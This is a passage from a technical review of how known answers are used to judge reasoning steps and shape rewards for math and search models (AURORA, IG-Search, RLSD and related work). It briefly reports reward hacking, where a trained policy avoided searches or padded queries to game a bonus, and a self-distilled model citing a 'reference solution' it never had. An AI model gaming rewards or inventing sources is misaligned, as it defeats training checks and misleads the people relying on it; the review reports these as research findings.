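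The scores on the separate parts of ProcessBench don't clearly support the explanation either. A judge that follows the outcome should do the most damage on hard problems, where solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. For the verdict-only verifier, the step vote's lead was 1.8 points on GSM8K, 0.5 on MATH, 0.8 on OlympiadBench and 1.6 on Omni-MATH. For the verifier that writes its reasoning, the lead was 1.5, 3.7, 3.7 and 1.2 points. Neither lead grows steadily with difficulty. This is only an indirect test, since poor labels on hard training problems could hurt a verifier on problems of every difficulty.

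A simpler explanation is that the step vote used 16 checks and the reference-guided judge used one. Separating the effect of voting from the effect of seeing the answer would require 16 checks by a judge that sees the answer, but Rahman and colleagues report no such vote in the main text or the appendix. That vote should help little if the problem is outcome-following, because all the checks would tend to err in the same direction, but it might beat everything in the table if the problem is ordinary noise.

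Checking 64,000 solutions sixteen times each takes about a million checks, each with a written explanation of every step. For a ten-step solution, sixteen checks are still far fewer generations than Monte Carlo labelling needs, although each check has to cover the whole solution.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can also rely too little on the answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on factual questions after replacing the correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges had to grade each candidate answer by the reference they were given. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the altered reference and the candidate answer were both "Bing Russell". The judge should have marked the candidate answer correct, but it reasoned that the right answer was Shere Khan and marked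 it incorrect.

Judges often departed from the reference when it conflicted with their own answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when they were replaced with random answers of the same type. When the candidate matched the altered reference, GPT-4o accepted it only 14% of the time. The loss almost disappeared in a separate test where the replacement was the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the grading procedure.

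Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference only partly reduced its loss on SciQ, from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it used the reasoning to argue against the reference. Larger models did not consistently do better, but models trained to reason at length did much better. In the same test, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Lee and colleagues call the weakness fundamental to current judges, but that seems too strong given GPT-5's results.

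The study covers verdicts on whole, short factual answers, so it provides no direct evidence about labelling steps. In step labelling, the reference is also usually right. A judge that disagrees with it has probably made a mistake in solving the problem, and may then mark a sound step as wrong because the step conflicts with that mistake. Occasionally the reference is wrong, and a judge that departs from it produces better labels than one that follows it. Lee and colleagues count every such departure as an error because they are testing whether judges follow instructions. In step labelling, disagreements between the judge and the reference are worth recording so that a person can check the problem.

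### When to show a judge the answer

Rahman and colleagues' clearest result is that showing the verifier the final answer works better when there is only enough computation to check each solution once. This held for both kinds of verifier. In AURORA, Tan and colleagues also show the answer to the models that label the training steps.

With enough computation to run many checks, voting on each step without the answer works at least about as well as using the answer. A developer who has the answers can still use them after the judging, by discarding any check that reaches the wrong verdict on the final answer. The judge then can't rely on the answer while assessing the steps, and the filtering takes almost no computation. It doesn't remove checks that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so the vote on individual steps is still necessary.

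Whether to show the judge the known answer also depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, a correct final answer is good evidence that the steps are sound, so showing the judge the known answer should prevent some false alarms. On olympiad problems, a correct final answer is poor evidence of sound steps, so hiding the known answer is probably safer when the solution gets it right. There is less reason to hide it when the solution's answer is wrong, since nearly all such solutions contain a wrong step and the judge only has to find it.

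A full worked solution is worth showing to the judge if it takes roughly the same approach as the solution under review. Otherwise, the judge can first rewrite the worked solution to follow that approach, as in Srivatsa and colleagues' corrected copies. The developer should check a sample of these rewrites before labelling at scale, because a rewrite that keeps the original mistake and forces the right answer at the end will mislead the judge about where the solution went wrong.

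## Giving the step verifier the answer as an input, then withholding it

A verifier trained on a judge's labels benefits from the known answer only indirectly, through those labels. The verifier can also take the answer as an input when it scores a solution, but then a developer needs to know how much accuracy it loses on questions without a known answer. In AURORA (February 2025), Tan and colleagues tested this by scoring solutions twice with the same verifier, once with the correct answer in its input and once without. Including the answer raised F1 by less than one point.

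### Reverse verification

Tan and colleagues call their method reverse verification, because the verifier can check a step backwards from the known result as well as forwards from the question. It reads the question, the steps so far and, in a random half of the training examples, the correct answer. In symbols, the score for step t is

p_t = f(question, A, steps 1 to t),

where A is the correct answer with probability ½ and is otherwise missing. Training minimises the average of (p_t − y_t)², where y_t is the label of step t. The model card of the released verifier, infly's *Universal-PRM-7B*, shows how the input looks in use. When there is no answer, a fixed sentence takes its place, stating that the question has no reference answer.

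The labels came from a 72-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. It assessed each solution under three prompts (the paper's appendix prints four), and the team combined its verdicts by voting and averaging. Averaging can produce fractional labels, which squared error handles easily. For example, if two of three verdicts on a step are positive, the label is 0.67. A score of 0.9 then gives a squared error of 0.05, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.32.

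Anyone using the released model should first check the scale of its scores. The model card's example is a correct five-step solution to a grade-school problem, and all five scores lie between 0.727 and 0.738, which seems low for such easy steps. The code passes the model's raw output x through the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Inverting this function gives raw outputs between 0.98 and 1.04, as one would expect from a model trained with squared error to output 1 for a correct step. If it was trained this way, a clearly wrong step should have a raw output near 0 and a printed score near 0.5. The natural cut-off would then be about 0.62, and a developer who used 0.5 would accept almost every step.

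### UniversalBench

ProcessBench consists of fairly short solutions from 2024 models and doesn't test a verifier on anything after the first error. Tan and colleagues built a second test, UniversalBench, which assesses a verifier's scores over the full solution and includes solutions from a wider range of policies. Four of its seven sets contain long solutions to problems from AIME, AMC, IMO and other olympiads, and the other three contain short solutions to GSM8K, MATH and olympiad problems.

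The table compares three verifiers trained from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The figures for long and short solutions are averages of the per-set scores on the model card.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | UniversalBench, long | UniversalBench, short | UniversalBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B (AURORA) | 74.3 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 54.0 | 81.1 | 65.6 |
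| Trained on PRM800K's human labels | 56.5 | 58.6 | 81.8 | 68.5 |

AURORA's verifier leads on both tests, and its lead over the Qwen team's verifier is largest on long solutions. But the verifier trained on human labels is 17 points behind the Qwen team's on ProcessBench and 3 points ahead of it on UniversalBench, so the two tests must measure rather different things. The people who trained AURORA's verifier also designed UniversalBench, so the test may favour their model even if nobody intended it.

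### What the answer added

| Test | F1, answer withheld | F1, answer supplied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalBench | 73.8 | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| ProcessBench | 73.7 | 74.3 | 0.6 |

These are averages over three random seeds. Tan and colleagues do not report how much the runs differed, so we can't compute an error bar for the gain. If single runs varied with a standard deviation of half a point, and the two conditions varied independently, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and a gain of 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both conditions use the same verifiers and solutions, so much of the noise should cancel. The gain also has the same sign on both tests, so it may well be real, though its size is uncertain.

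A difference of 0.6 points amounts to very few verdicts. At the accuracy these verifiers reach on the MATH part of ProcessBench, it means finding the first error in five or six more of the 594 flawed solutions, or accepting about seven more of the 406 sound ones.

AURORA's verifier performs almost as well on both tests when the answer is withheld, even though it trained with the answer half the time. This is mostly encouraging for developers who have to score solutions without known answers.

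### Which condition the headline scores used

The headline scores are 74.3 on ProcessBench and 74.5 on UniversalBench. Neither the paper's tables nor the model card states whether the verifier was given the answer, but judging from the scores, it probably was. The ProcessBench score matches the score with the answer. On UniversalBench, the scores on the seven sets average 74.56, which rounds to the 74.6 reported with the answer and is well above the 73.8 without it.

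Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reads only the question and the solution, and scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. With the answer withheld, AURORA's lead over it would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.2. The 0.8-point lead comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where AURORA's verifier scores 85.8 and Qwen's scores 82.4. The two differ by 0.1 on each of the other three parts. GSM8K is also the smallest part, so a few verdicts change its score a lot. The two verifiers are best treated as tied on ProcessBench. On UniversalBench, AURORA's verifier leads by about 8 points even without the answer.

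### How many verdicts an answer could change

The MATH part of ProcessBench has 500 solutions with wrong answers and 500 with right ones. All the wrong-answer solutions contain an error, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the rare ones in which annotators found none.

AURORA's scores are not broken down this way, but Zhang and colleagues report enough detail for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has nearly the same F1 on MATH (77.6 against 77.7). Their verifier locates 68.0% of all the first errors, including 68.1% of those in the 94 flawed solutions with right answers, and accepts 90.4% of the sound solutions. That gives these counts:

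| Solutions | Number | Correct verdicts without the answer | Incorrect verdicts | What comparing answers suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 500 | 340 | 160 | There is an error somewhere |
| Right answer, flawed | 94 | 64 | 30 | Nothing is wrong (misleading) |
| Right answer, sound | 406 | 367 | 39 | Nothing is wrong |

Giving the verifier the final answer could help with the 160 errors it failed to locate and the 39 false alarms, 199 verdicts in all. It could hurt in the 64 cases where the verifier correctly found a flaw in a solution whose final answer was right.

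The 160 include two kinds of mistake that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. In an under-critical mistake, the verifier accepts a flawed solution. In inaccurate step identification, it reports an error but names the wrong step. (The paper calls a false alarm on a sound solution an over-critical mistake.) A known answer only partly corrects an under-critical mistake, because the verifier still has to find the faulty step. It adds almost nothing in inaccurate step identification, because the verifier has already reported an error.

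Suppose a verifier accepted every solution whose final answer matched the known one. It would accept all 406 sound solutions, but also the 94 flawed ones with right answers, losing its 64 correct verdicts on those. It would then locate only 340 of the 594 errors (57.2%), and F1 would fall from 77.6 to 72.8. To return to 77.6, it would have to locate 37 more errors in the wrong-answer solutions. On Omni-MATH, where about half of the right-answer solutions are flawed, F1 would fall from 66.3 to 53.0 by the same calculation.

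A verifier's score depends heavily on whether the test gives credit for detecting an error or only for locating it. On ProcessBench's MATH part, a rule that compares only the final answers and reads no steps would flag 500 of the 594 flawed solutions and pass every sound one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 92%. If it then picked a step at random in each flagged solution, it would be right about one time in seven, and its ProcessBench F1 would be around 22.

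### How prompted judges use it

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) measures error detection and error location separately, using prompted judges instead of a trained verifier. Eight models judged 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When the judges were given a final answer certified as correct, their average balanced accuracy in detecting errors rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. The share of errors they located exactly rose by fewer percentage points, from 26.1% to 37.9%.

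The judges missed 16.5% of errors when they had the answer, compared with 38.3% when they didn't. But the share of errors they located correctly rose by only about half as much. Flags placed after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%, as one would expect if the judges worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did. ProcessBench would give no credit for those late flags.

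The judges showed no sign of a gain on flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The share they flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). There were only 24 such solutions, and in 22 of them the error was repaired, incidental or too small to affect the answer, so the result is weak evidence about solutions whose main argument fails.

When the judges saw the answer while revising their earlier verdicts, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed. Compared with judges who reconsidered without the answer, they withdrew 41 percentage points more of their false flags on sound solutions, but also 19 points more of their correct flags on flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

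These rates allow a rough estimate for the MATH part of ProcessBench. They would remove about 16 of the 39 false alarms counted above and lose about 12 of the 64 correct verdicts. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 160 unlocated errors their verifier missed entirely. If it missed 80, the answer would expose about 75 of them, and a judge might locate half of those correctly, which would raise F1 from 77.6 to about 82. If it missed only 40, F1 would rise to about 80. The estimate applies rates from hard physics to school competition problems, so it shows only that a gain of two to four points is plausible for a judge that reads the whole solution.

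A worked solution may help a verifier more than the final answer alone. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a judge received both a full derivation and the final answer. On 200 ProcessBench solutions, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, it located the first error exactly in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and to within one step in 94, and it accepted 97 of the 100 error-free ones. Those rates would give an F1 of 90.6. The paper reports this check to validate its judge and includes no run without the reference, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to the reference and how much to the judge's own ability.

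In that paper's main experiment, the same judge failed to find an error in only 32 of roughly 1,800 solutions with wrong answers. A judge that can see the correct answer almost never passes such a solution, but this low rate is not evidence that it locates the error correctly.

### Why AURORA's verifier gains so little

The counts leave room for a gain several times larger than 0.6 points, so the gain can't be this small only because an answer doesn't show where an error is. The most likely additional reason is that AURORA's verifier is given the solution only up to the step it is scoring. At step 3 of the pencil problem, its input includes the correct answer, 21, and the bad subtraction, but not the solution's own answer, 26. It could still detect the mismatch by working ahead, since 52 ÷ 2 is not 21, but earlier in a long solution it would have to solve the rest of the problem to do so.

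For this kind of verifier, comparing answers mostly affects the score of the final step. If the verifier missed an earlier first error, a low score at the end still marks the wrong step as the first error, and ProcessBench counts that as a failure. A matching answer also can't undo a false alarm at step 2, because the verifier has already scored that step. A judge that reads the complete solution first can reconsider the earlier step in both cases. On UniversalBench, later steps also count, so the answer might be slightly more useful there. The gain was slightly larger (0.8 versus 0.6), but the difference is too small to support this idea.

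The starting model's ability may also reduce the gain from supplying the answer. A well-posed question has only one correct answer, so a verifier that could already solve every question would gain nothing from being given the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, majority voting over eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that AURORA starts from, correctly answers 87.1% of MATH problems but only 44.4% of OlympiadBench problems. The verifier scores steps without first writing out a solution, so it can't use all of this ability, but it may often be able to identify where a calculation should lead. If this were the main reason for the reduced gain, the gain should be larger on olympiad problems than on MATH.

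Training may also explain the result. The judge saw the answer when it made the labels, so the verifier had already benefited from the answer in both conditions, and the ablation measures only the gain from reading it again during scoring. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues found that showing the answer to a judge improved the verifiers trained on its labels by 2.5 to 3.4 points. Such labels may not make the answer redundant as an input, however. If the judge sometimes based its labels on the outcome instead of checking the steps, they would partly depend on whether the answers matched, and training would reward the verifier for reading the answer.

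The second explanation is that half of the training examples had no answer, so the verifier had to learn to score steps without one and may have used the same method on every example. But on the other half, training would still have favored using the answer wherever that lowered the penalty. Missing answers could therefore explain a small gain if training was too short for the verifier to learn both methods, or if the answer seldom helped it score individual steps.

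The form of the reference matters too. The model card's example supplies a full worked solution instead of just the final answer, which gives the verifier intermediate values to check steps against. Worked solutions helped most of the judges that Srivatsa and colleagues tested, but the one tuned for solving mathematics did worse with them on grade-school problems. AURORA's starting model is also tuned for solving mathematics.

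### Runs that would separate these explanations

Four more training runs would resolve much of what the ablation leaves open. Each would use the same solutions and starting model. Each verifier trained with answers in its input would be tested both with and without them.

| Answer in the training input | Judge saw the answer when labelling | What the run would test |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | Whether reverse verification improves on the labels alone |
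| Always | Yes | Whether hiding half of the answers weakened their effect |
| Half of the time | No | Whether the answer adds more when the labels don't already reflect it |
| Never | No | How well the verifier does when no answer enters at any point |

The first run matters most to someone who will never have answers when scoring. If that verifier scored 73.7 on ProcessBench without the answer, the same as AURORA's, then training with answers would have brought no benefit once they were removed. If it scored lower, then training with answers would have improved AURORA's verifier even when it scores without them. In the second run, a much larger gap between the scores with and without the answer would mean that AURORA's random withholding had made its verifier less dependent on the answer. A developer would then want to know whether the with-answer score had risen or the without-answer score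 had fallen, since either change would widen the gap.

A developer could test the effect of reading only the steps so far by training a verifier that sees the complete solution before it scores any step. This would also need new training, because AURORA's verifier has learned to judge the last step it is shown.

An easier check needs no training, only a deliberately wrong answer in the input. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, seven of the judges examined flawed solutions after being told that each solution's wrong answer was correct. They flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when given no answer. The judges had located the error exactly without a reference in 177 cases, and in 98 of these, being given the wrong answer led them to pass the solution. To run this check on AURORA's verifier, one would supply 26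 as the answer to the pencil problem and see how the score of step 3 changed. If scores across many such solutions hardly changed, the verifier would be making little use of the answer. If they rose sharply, the verifier would depend strongly on the answer despite the small average gain, and a wrong entry in an answer key could cause serious scoring errors. Such entries are not rare in hard collections. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically unsound.

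## Rewarding steps during training by how well they fit the known answer

A developer who wants a better policy and doesn't need a verifier can use the known answer directly in reinforcement learning. The policy is a language model, so it can compute the probability of the correct answer. Some methods measure how much each step raises that probability. Others add the correct answer to the policy's prompt and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in a solution the policy has already written.

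### Raising the probability of the answer

If a* is the known answer, the gain from step t is

log P(a* | question, steps 1 to t) − log P(a* | question, steps 1 to t − 1).

Suppose the policy in the pencil problem gives the answer 21 a probability of 0.30 after step 2 and 0.06 after the bad subtraction in step 3. The gain from step 3 is then log(0.06/0.30) = −1.6. Researchers usually call this change in log probability "information gain".

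Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, use a version of it to train a model that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They score only the search queries. For each query, they compare the documents it retrieved with random documents taken from other questions:

IG = log P(a* | real documents) − average of log P(a* | random documents).

The average covers three random sets, and each log-probability is divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Comparing against no documents instead would make the two contexts differ in length as well as content. When the team tried this, average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 43.0% to 40.3%.

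In one of their examples, the question is who the father of the father of modern experimental psychology was. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" was −1.82 per token with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones. The gain is 1.72, so the retrieved documents made each token of the answer about 5.6 times as probable.

Training adds a bonus to the reward of each query token, equal to 0.3 × IG divided by the number of tokens in the query. If the psychology query has six tokens, each gets a bonus of about 0.09. The rest of the solution keeps its ordinary reward. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the solution succeeds, so it can still separate good queries from bad ones when every solution in the group fails.

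The raw score is unreliable when the model can already answer the question. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model sensibly searched for "Eiffel Tower completion year". The retrieved page mentioned both 1887 and 1889, which made the right answer slightly less probable than random documents did, so the query scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore set every score between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero.

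The bonus also needed safeguards against reward hacking, even though it doesn't come from a separately trained reward model. With full penalties for negative scores, the policy learned to avoid searching, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, so the method multiplies negative scores by 0.1. Without the division by query length, the policy learned to write needlessly long queries, and accuracy was 40.8%.

With these corrections, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.0%, compared with 40.3% for the same training without the bonus. Each training step took about 6.4% longer. The improvement was 4.9 points on Bamboogle and 3.4 on HotpotQA, two sets whose questions need several facts, and 1.1 points on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. The score only measures whether the documents immediately make the final answer more probable, so a query that finds a necessary intermediate fact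 could score close to zero.

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, avoid that limitation by using Setlur and colleagues' progress measure on a different scale, with M runs of the agent from each prefix:

g = (success rate after − success rate before) × M/2.

With M = 8, a search that raises the success rate from 2/8 to 5/8 scores 1.5. The measure credits an intermediate fact if the agent can use it later, but every run involves more searches and tool calls.

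To avoid this computation while training an agent, PRInTS uses a separate 4-billion-parameter verifier that predicts the gain. Lee and colleagues trained it on a little over 2,000 pairs of steps for which they had computed the gain. They rewarded it for predicting each step's gain accurately and for ranking the better step of each pair higher. Once trained, the verifier doesn't need the known answer. It also keeps a running summary of the agent's work and uses that instead of the full history.

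In use, the agent proposes four possible next steps and the verifier picks one. Average accuracy on three sets of research questions rose from 29.5% to 38.8% with Qwen3-32B as the agent, and from 62.9% to 66.8% with Tongyi DeepResearch, a model specialised for such questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on only one of the sets, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 44.0%. A verifier trained from the same model and annotations to give yes-or-no verdicts raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only to 31.0%, so graded scores and summaries seem to matter a lot.

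Accuracy improved with up to eight candidates but declined at sixteen. With more candidates, the verifier more often scored steps that seemed likely to find more information above steps that gave the final answer, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. An agent trained on these scores might also learn to keep looking for information instead of answering. Lee and colleagues haven't tried such training because of its cost.

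### Rereading the solution with the answer in view

On-policy self-distillation uses one model in two roles. As the student, the model writes a solution from the question alone. As the teacher, it also sees extra information in its prompt, such as the answer or a worked solution, and computes the probability of each token in the student's solution given this information. Scoring takes only one additional pass over the text because the teacher doesn't write anything.

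The original method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that this can teach the student to act as if it had the teacher's extra information. One trained model wrote that "the reference solution" contradicted its calculation, although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such cases became more common during training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined.

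They explain this with a decomposition of the training loss:

loss = (distance from the student to the average teacher) + I(next token; extra information | question, text so far).

The average teacher is the teacher's predictions averaged over all the references that might accompany a question. A student without the reference can at best match this average. The second term measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the particular reference, and no student can reduce it. Once the student is close to the average, the updates mostly reflect the individual references, and the student starts to learn which reference tends to go with which question.

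Yang and colleagues therefore let the outcome decide whether training makes a solution more or less probable, and use the teacher only to decide how much each token counts. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means rewards for correct final answers. They call the combination RLSD. For token y_t, the log-ratio is

Δ_t = log P(y_t | question, answer, text so far) − log P(y_t | question, text so far).

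Let A be the solution's reward after the group adjustment, which is positive for right solutions and negative for wrong ones. The token's weight is

w_t = exp(sign(A) · Δ_t).

In a right solution, a token that the answer makes more probable gets extra credit. In a wrong solution, a token that the answer makes less probable gets extra blame. The weight is always positive, so it can't reverse the direction set by the outcome. To stop single tokens from dominating, the method clips the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, then mixes it with the ordinary reward:

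token reward = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t)].

Suppose the pencil solution has A = −0.58, as in the earlier example with 4 right solutions out of 16. The policy gives the wrong result "52" a probability of 0.20 without the answer in the prompt and 0.05 with the answer, 21, included. The log-ratio is log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, the weight is 4, and clipping reduces it to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the token's reward is −0.58 × 1.1 = −0.64. For a correct token in the same solution, the weighting can shrink the penalty only to −0.58 × 0.9 = −0.52, so training still makes the two correct multiplications less probable, though by slightly less than it would without the weighting.

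The teacher needs only the final answer. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images and tested it on five sets of visual reasoning problems. The model's average accuracy was 51.5% before training, 53.9% after training with GRPO (the outcome-only algorithm behind R1-Zero) and 56.2% with RLSD. Training the model to match the teacher directly gave 52.5%, even though that teacher had complete worked solutions.

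The 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large given how little the teacher can affect rewards under the stated settings. λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 training steps, and the reported results come from step 200. The teacher can therefore change a token's reward by at most 10% at the start and has no effect during the last three quarters of training.

### What credit each token deserves

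Ideally, a token would get credit for how much it raises the chance of success. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, derive this credit by asking how the policy's next-token probabilities would change if one looked only at its successful solutions. Let h be the question and the text so far, and y a possible next token. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | h, success) = P(y | h) × P(success | h, y) / P(success | h).

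Conditioning on success thus multiplies the token's probability by the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. If the policy succeeds 40% of the time from the current text and 60% of the time after writing the token y, the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If y's probability was 0.20, it rises to 0.30 among successful solutions.

The other tokens have a combined probability of 0.80. They must succeed 35% of the time on average, because 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.40. Their factor is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, which lowers their combined probability to 0.70 and offsets y's gain.

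The logarithm of the factor, log 1.5 = 0.41, plays the same role as the change in value that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use as a step reward, except that it uses the ratio of the two values instead of their difference. If the teacher's probabilities in RLSD were the policy's probabilities conditioned on success, then the weight of a token in a correct solution, before clipping, would equal the factor.

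But adding the answer to the prompt differs from conditioning on success. To produce the factor of 1.5, the model would have to predict how often it would reach the answer from each possible next token. Knowing that the solution should end at 21 doesn't show which of two ways of continuing the algebra is more likely to get there. The answer can also change a token's probability for reasons unrelated to success, for instance by making phrases that express doubt less likely.

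Using Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of tokens a policy has already written changes when the prompt includes a worked solution or the final answer. With full worked solutions, the average change was 0.90 on one set of problems and 0.53 on another. With only the final answer, it was 0.089 on MATH problems with numerical answers and 0.039 on AIME problems. A change of 0.039 alters a token's probability by about 4%. The problem sets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the worked solutions.

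They explain the weak signal by the limited information in an answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most log 1000 = 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Spread over about 500 tokens, that is 0.014 nats per token. However, a yes-or-no outcome carries at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, so even ideal credit would contain less information than this limit allows. A small average is not a problem in itself, because most tokens barely affect the chance of success.

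The location of the signal is better evidence. When only the answer is in the prompt, the changes stay nearly flat for most of the solution and rise towards the end, where the model states its answer. They don't peak where a failed solution first departs from a successful one.

To fix this, they give the teacher both the answer and a successful solution the policy wrote to the same question. Reinforcement learning already generates such solutions, and each one is an exact sample from the policy conditioned on success. With this teacher, about 55% of the total change falls within eight tokens of the point where the failed solution first differs from the successful one, compared with less than a fifth when the teacher is given only the answer.

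The first difference between two solutions may come before the first mistake. Two solutions to the pencil problem might differ in their opening words, long before either reaches the subtraction, so a single comparison can put the credit in the wrong place. Li and colleagues argue that the updates are still right on average over many successful solutions, because the next tokens in those solutions follow the ideal distribution.

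The method also needs at least one success. If the policy solves a question with probability p and writes G solutions, the expected share of solutions that fail but have a successful one to learn from is

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)).

Suppose the model writes eight independent solutions to a question, each with probability p of being correct. On average, 65% of the solutions will be wrong but have at least one correct solution among the other seven when p = 0.25, compared with only 13% when p = 0.02. For the remaining wrong solutions, the teacher has only the final answer, which gives little guidance on the hardest questions, where such cases are most common. On AIME 2025, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 21.6% for GRPO and 25.3% for RLSD.

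### Checking the scores before training on them

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, recommend checking three things before using such token scores as rewards: whether the scores track success, whether the extra information describes the same solution it helps to score, and what the training loss does with the scores.

For the first check, they average the token scores over each solution and calculate how often a correct solution scores above an incorrect one. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random scores. Accurate credit should give a much higher AUC, because value ends at 1 in a correct solution and at 0 in an incorrect one.

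One experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on AIME 2025. For each solution, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities with the two explanations in the prompt. The AUC was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. An external judge given the same material picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the explanations evidently contained useful information that gpt-oss-20b's token probabilities didn't reflect.

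The second check matters because an explanation written about a solution can make that solution's wording more probable, whether the solution is right or wrong. In a separate comparison, the AUC was 0.588 when each solution was scored with its own explanation, but 0.512 or 0.416, depending on the type of explanation, when the explanation came from another solution to the same problem. A known final answer avoids this because it exists before the policy writes anything.

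For the third check, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model with five ways of adding the token scores to the outcome reward. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% from outcome rewards alone. In a separate analysis, between 57% and 71% of the total size of the token rewards fell on the 10% of tokens where the policy was least certain. Their method also subtracts the average score at each position, which can turn a negative score into a positive one.

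These failures don't directly apply to RLSD. The explanations contained much more than a final answer. Adding a score to the outcome reward can also reverse the direction of a token's update, which RLSD's weights cannot do.

Nguyen and colleagues also report success training Qwen3-8B to match a teacher that had only the correct answer to biology questions in its prompt. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% without extended reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. The AUCs were 0.924 and 0.813, respectively. The AUC can rule out a bad score, but a high AUC doesn't prove that the reasoning steps got the right credit. If the prompt contains the correct answer, a solution that ends with that answer can score well because of its last few tokens.

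### Reported gains and harms

Other teams have since compared RLSD with GRPO while testing their own methods. In *H²SD*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) included logic puzzles as well as mathematics, and gave the teacher hints with intermediate steps in addition to the answer.

| Test | Model | GRPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning, Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| AIME 2025, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 21.6 | 25.3 |
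| AIME 2025, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics, Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics, Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Puzzles and mathematics, Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles and mathematics, Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 27.2 | 25.1 |

RLSD beat GRPO in the first two teams' tests but lost in the third team's. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, although Li and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging 16 attempts per question. Any advantage of RLSD seems to depend on the task and settings.

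Cai and colleagues use RLSD's weights only for correct solutions. For wrong ones, they train the student to match a teacher that has the hint. This raised the overall averages to 50.1% and 36.5%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the puzzles. In mathematics, the gain over GRPO was about 0.7 points for both models. Reweighting tokens the policy has already written can't teach it what it should have written instead, and the puzzle results suggest that this limitation matters when the policy mostly fails.

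*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the harms of self-distillation in mathematics. The largest it cites comes from Kaur and colleagues, who tested five models trained to reason at length. Giving the teacher a full worked solution lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. A teacher that has the solution rarely needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so training makes the student use them less, even though it needs them when it has no solution to consult. Giving the teacher the same information helped models that had not been trained to reason at length.

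Self-distillation can also make a policy's solutions less varied. Robert and Qader cite a result by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Training would therefore lower the highest accuracy a developer could reach by generating 16 solutions and selecting one with a verifier.

Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher, because the student cannot reconstruct it when solving a new problem, but they describe this ranking as only partially supported. The measured harm comes from an experiment in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The weaker model scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had no extra information and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. In self-distillation itself, the bare answer neither helped nor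 harmed. This fits the weak signal that Li and colleagues measured, and suggests that showing the teacher only the answer is more likely to have no effect than to damage the model.

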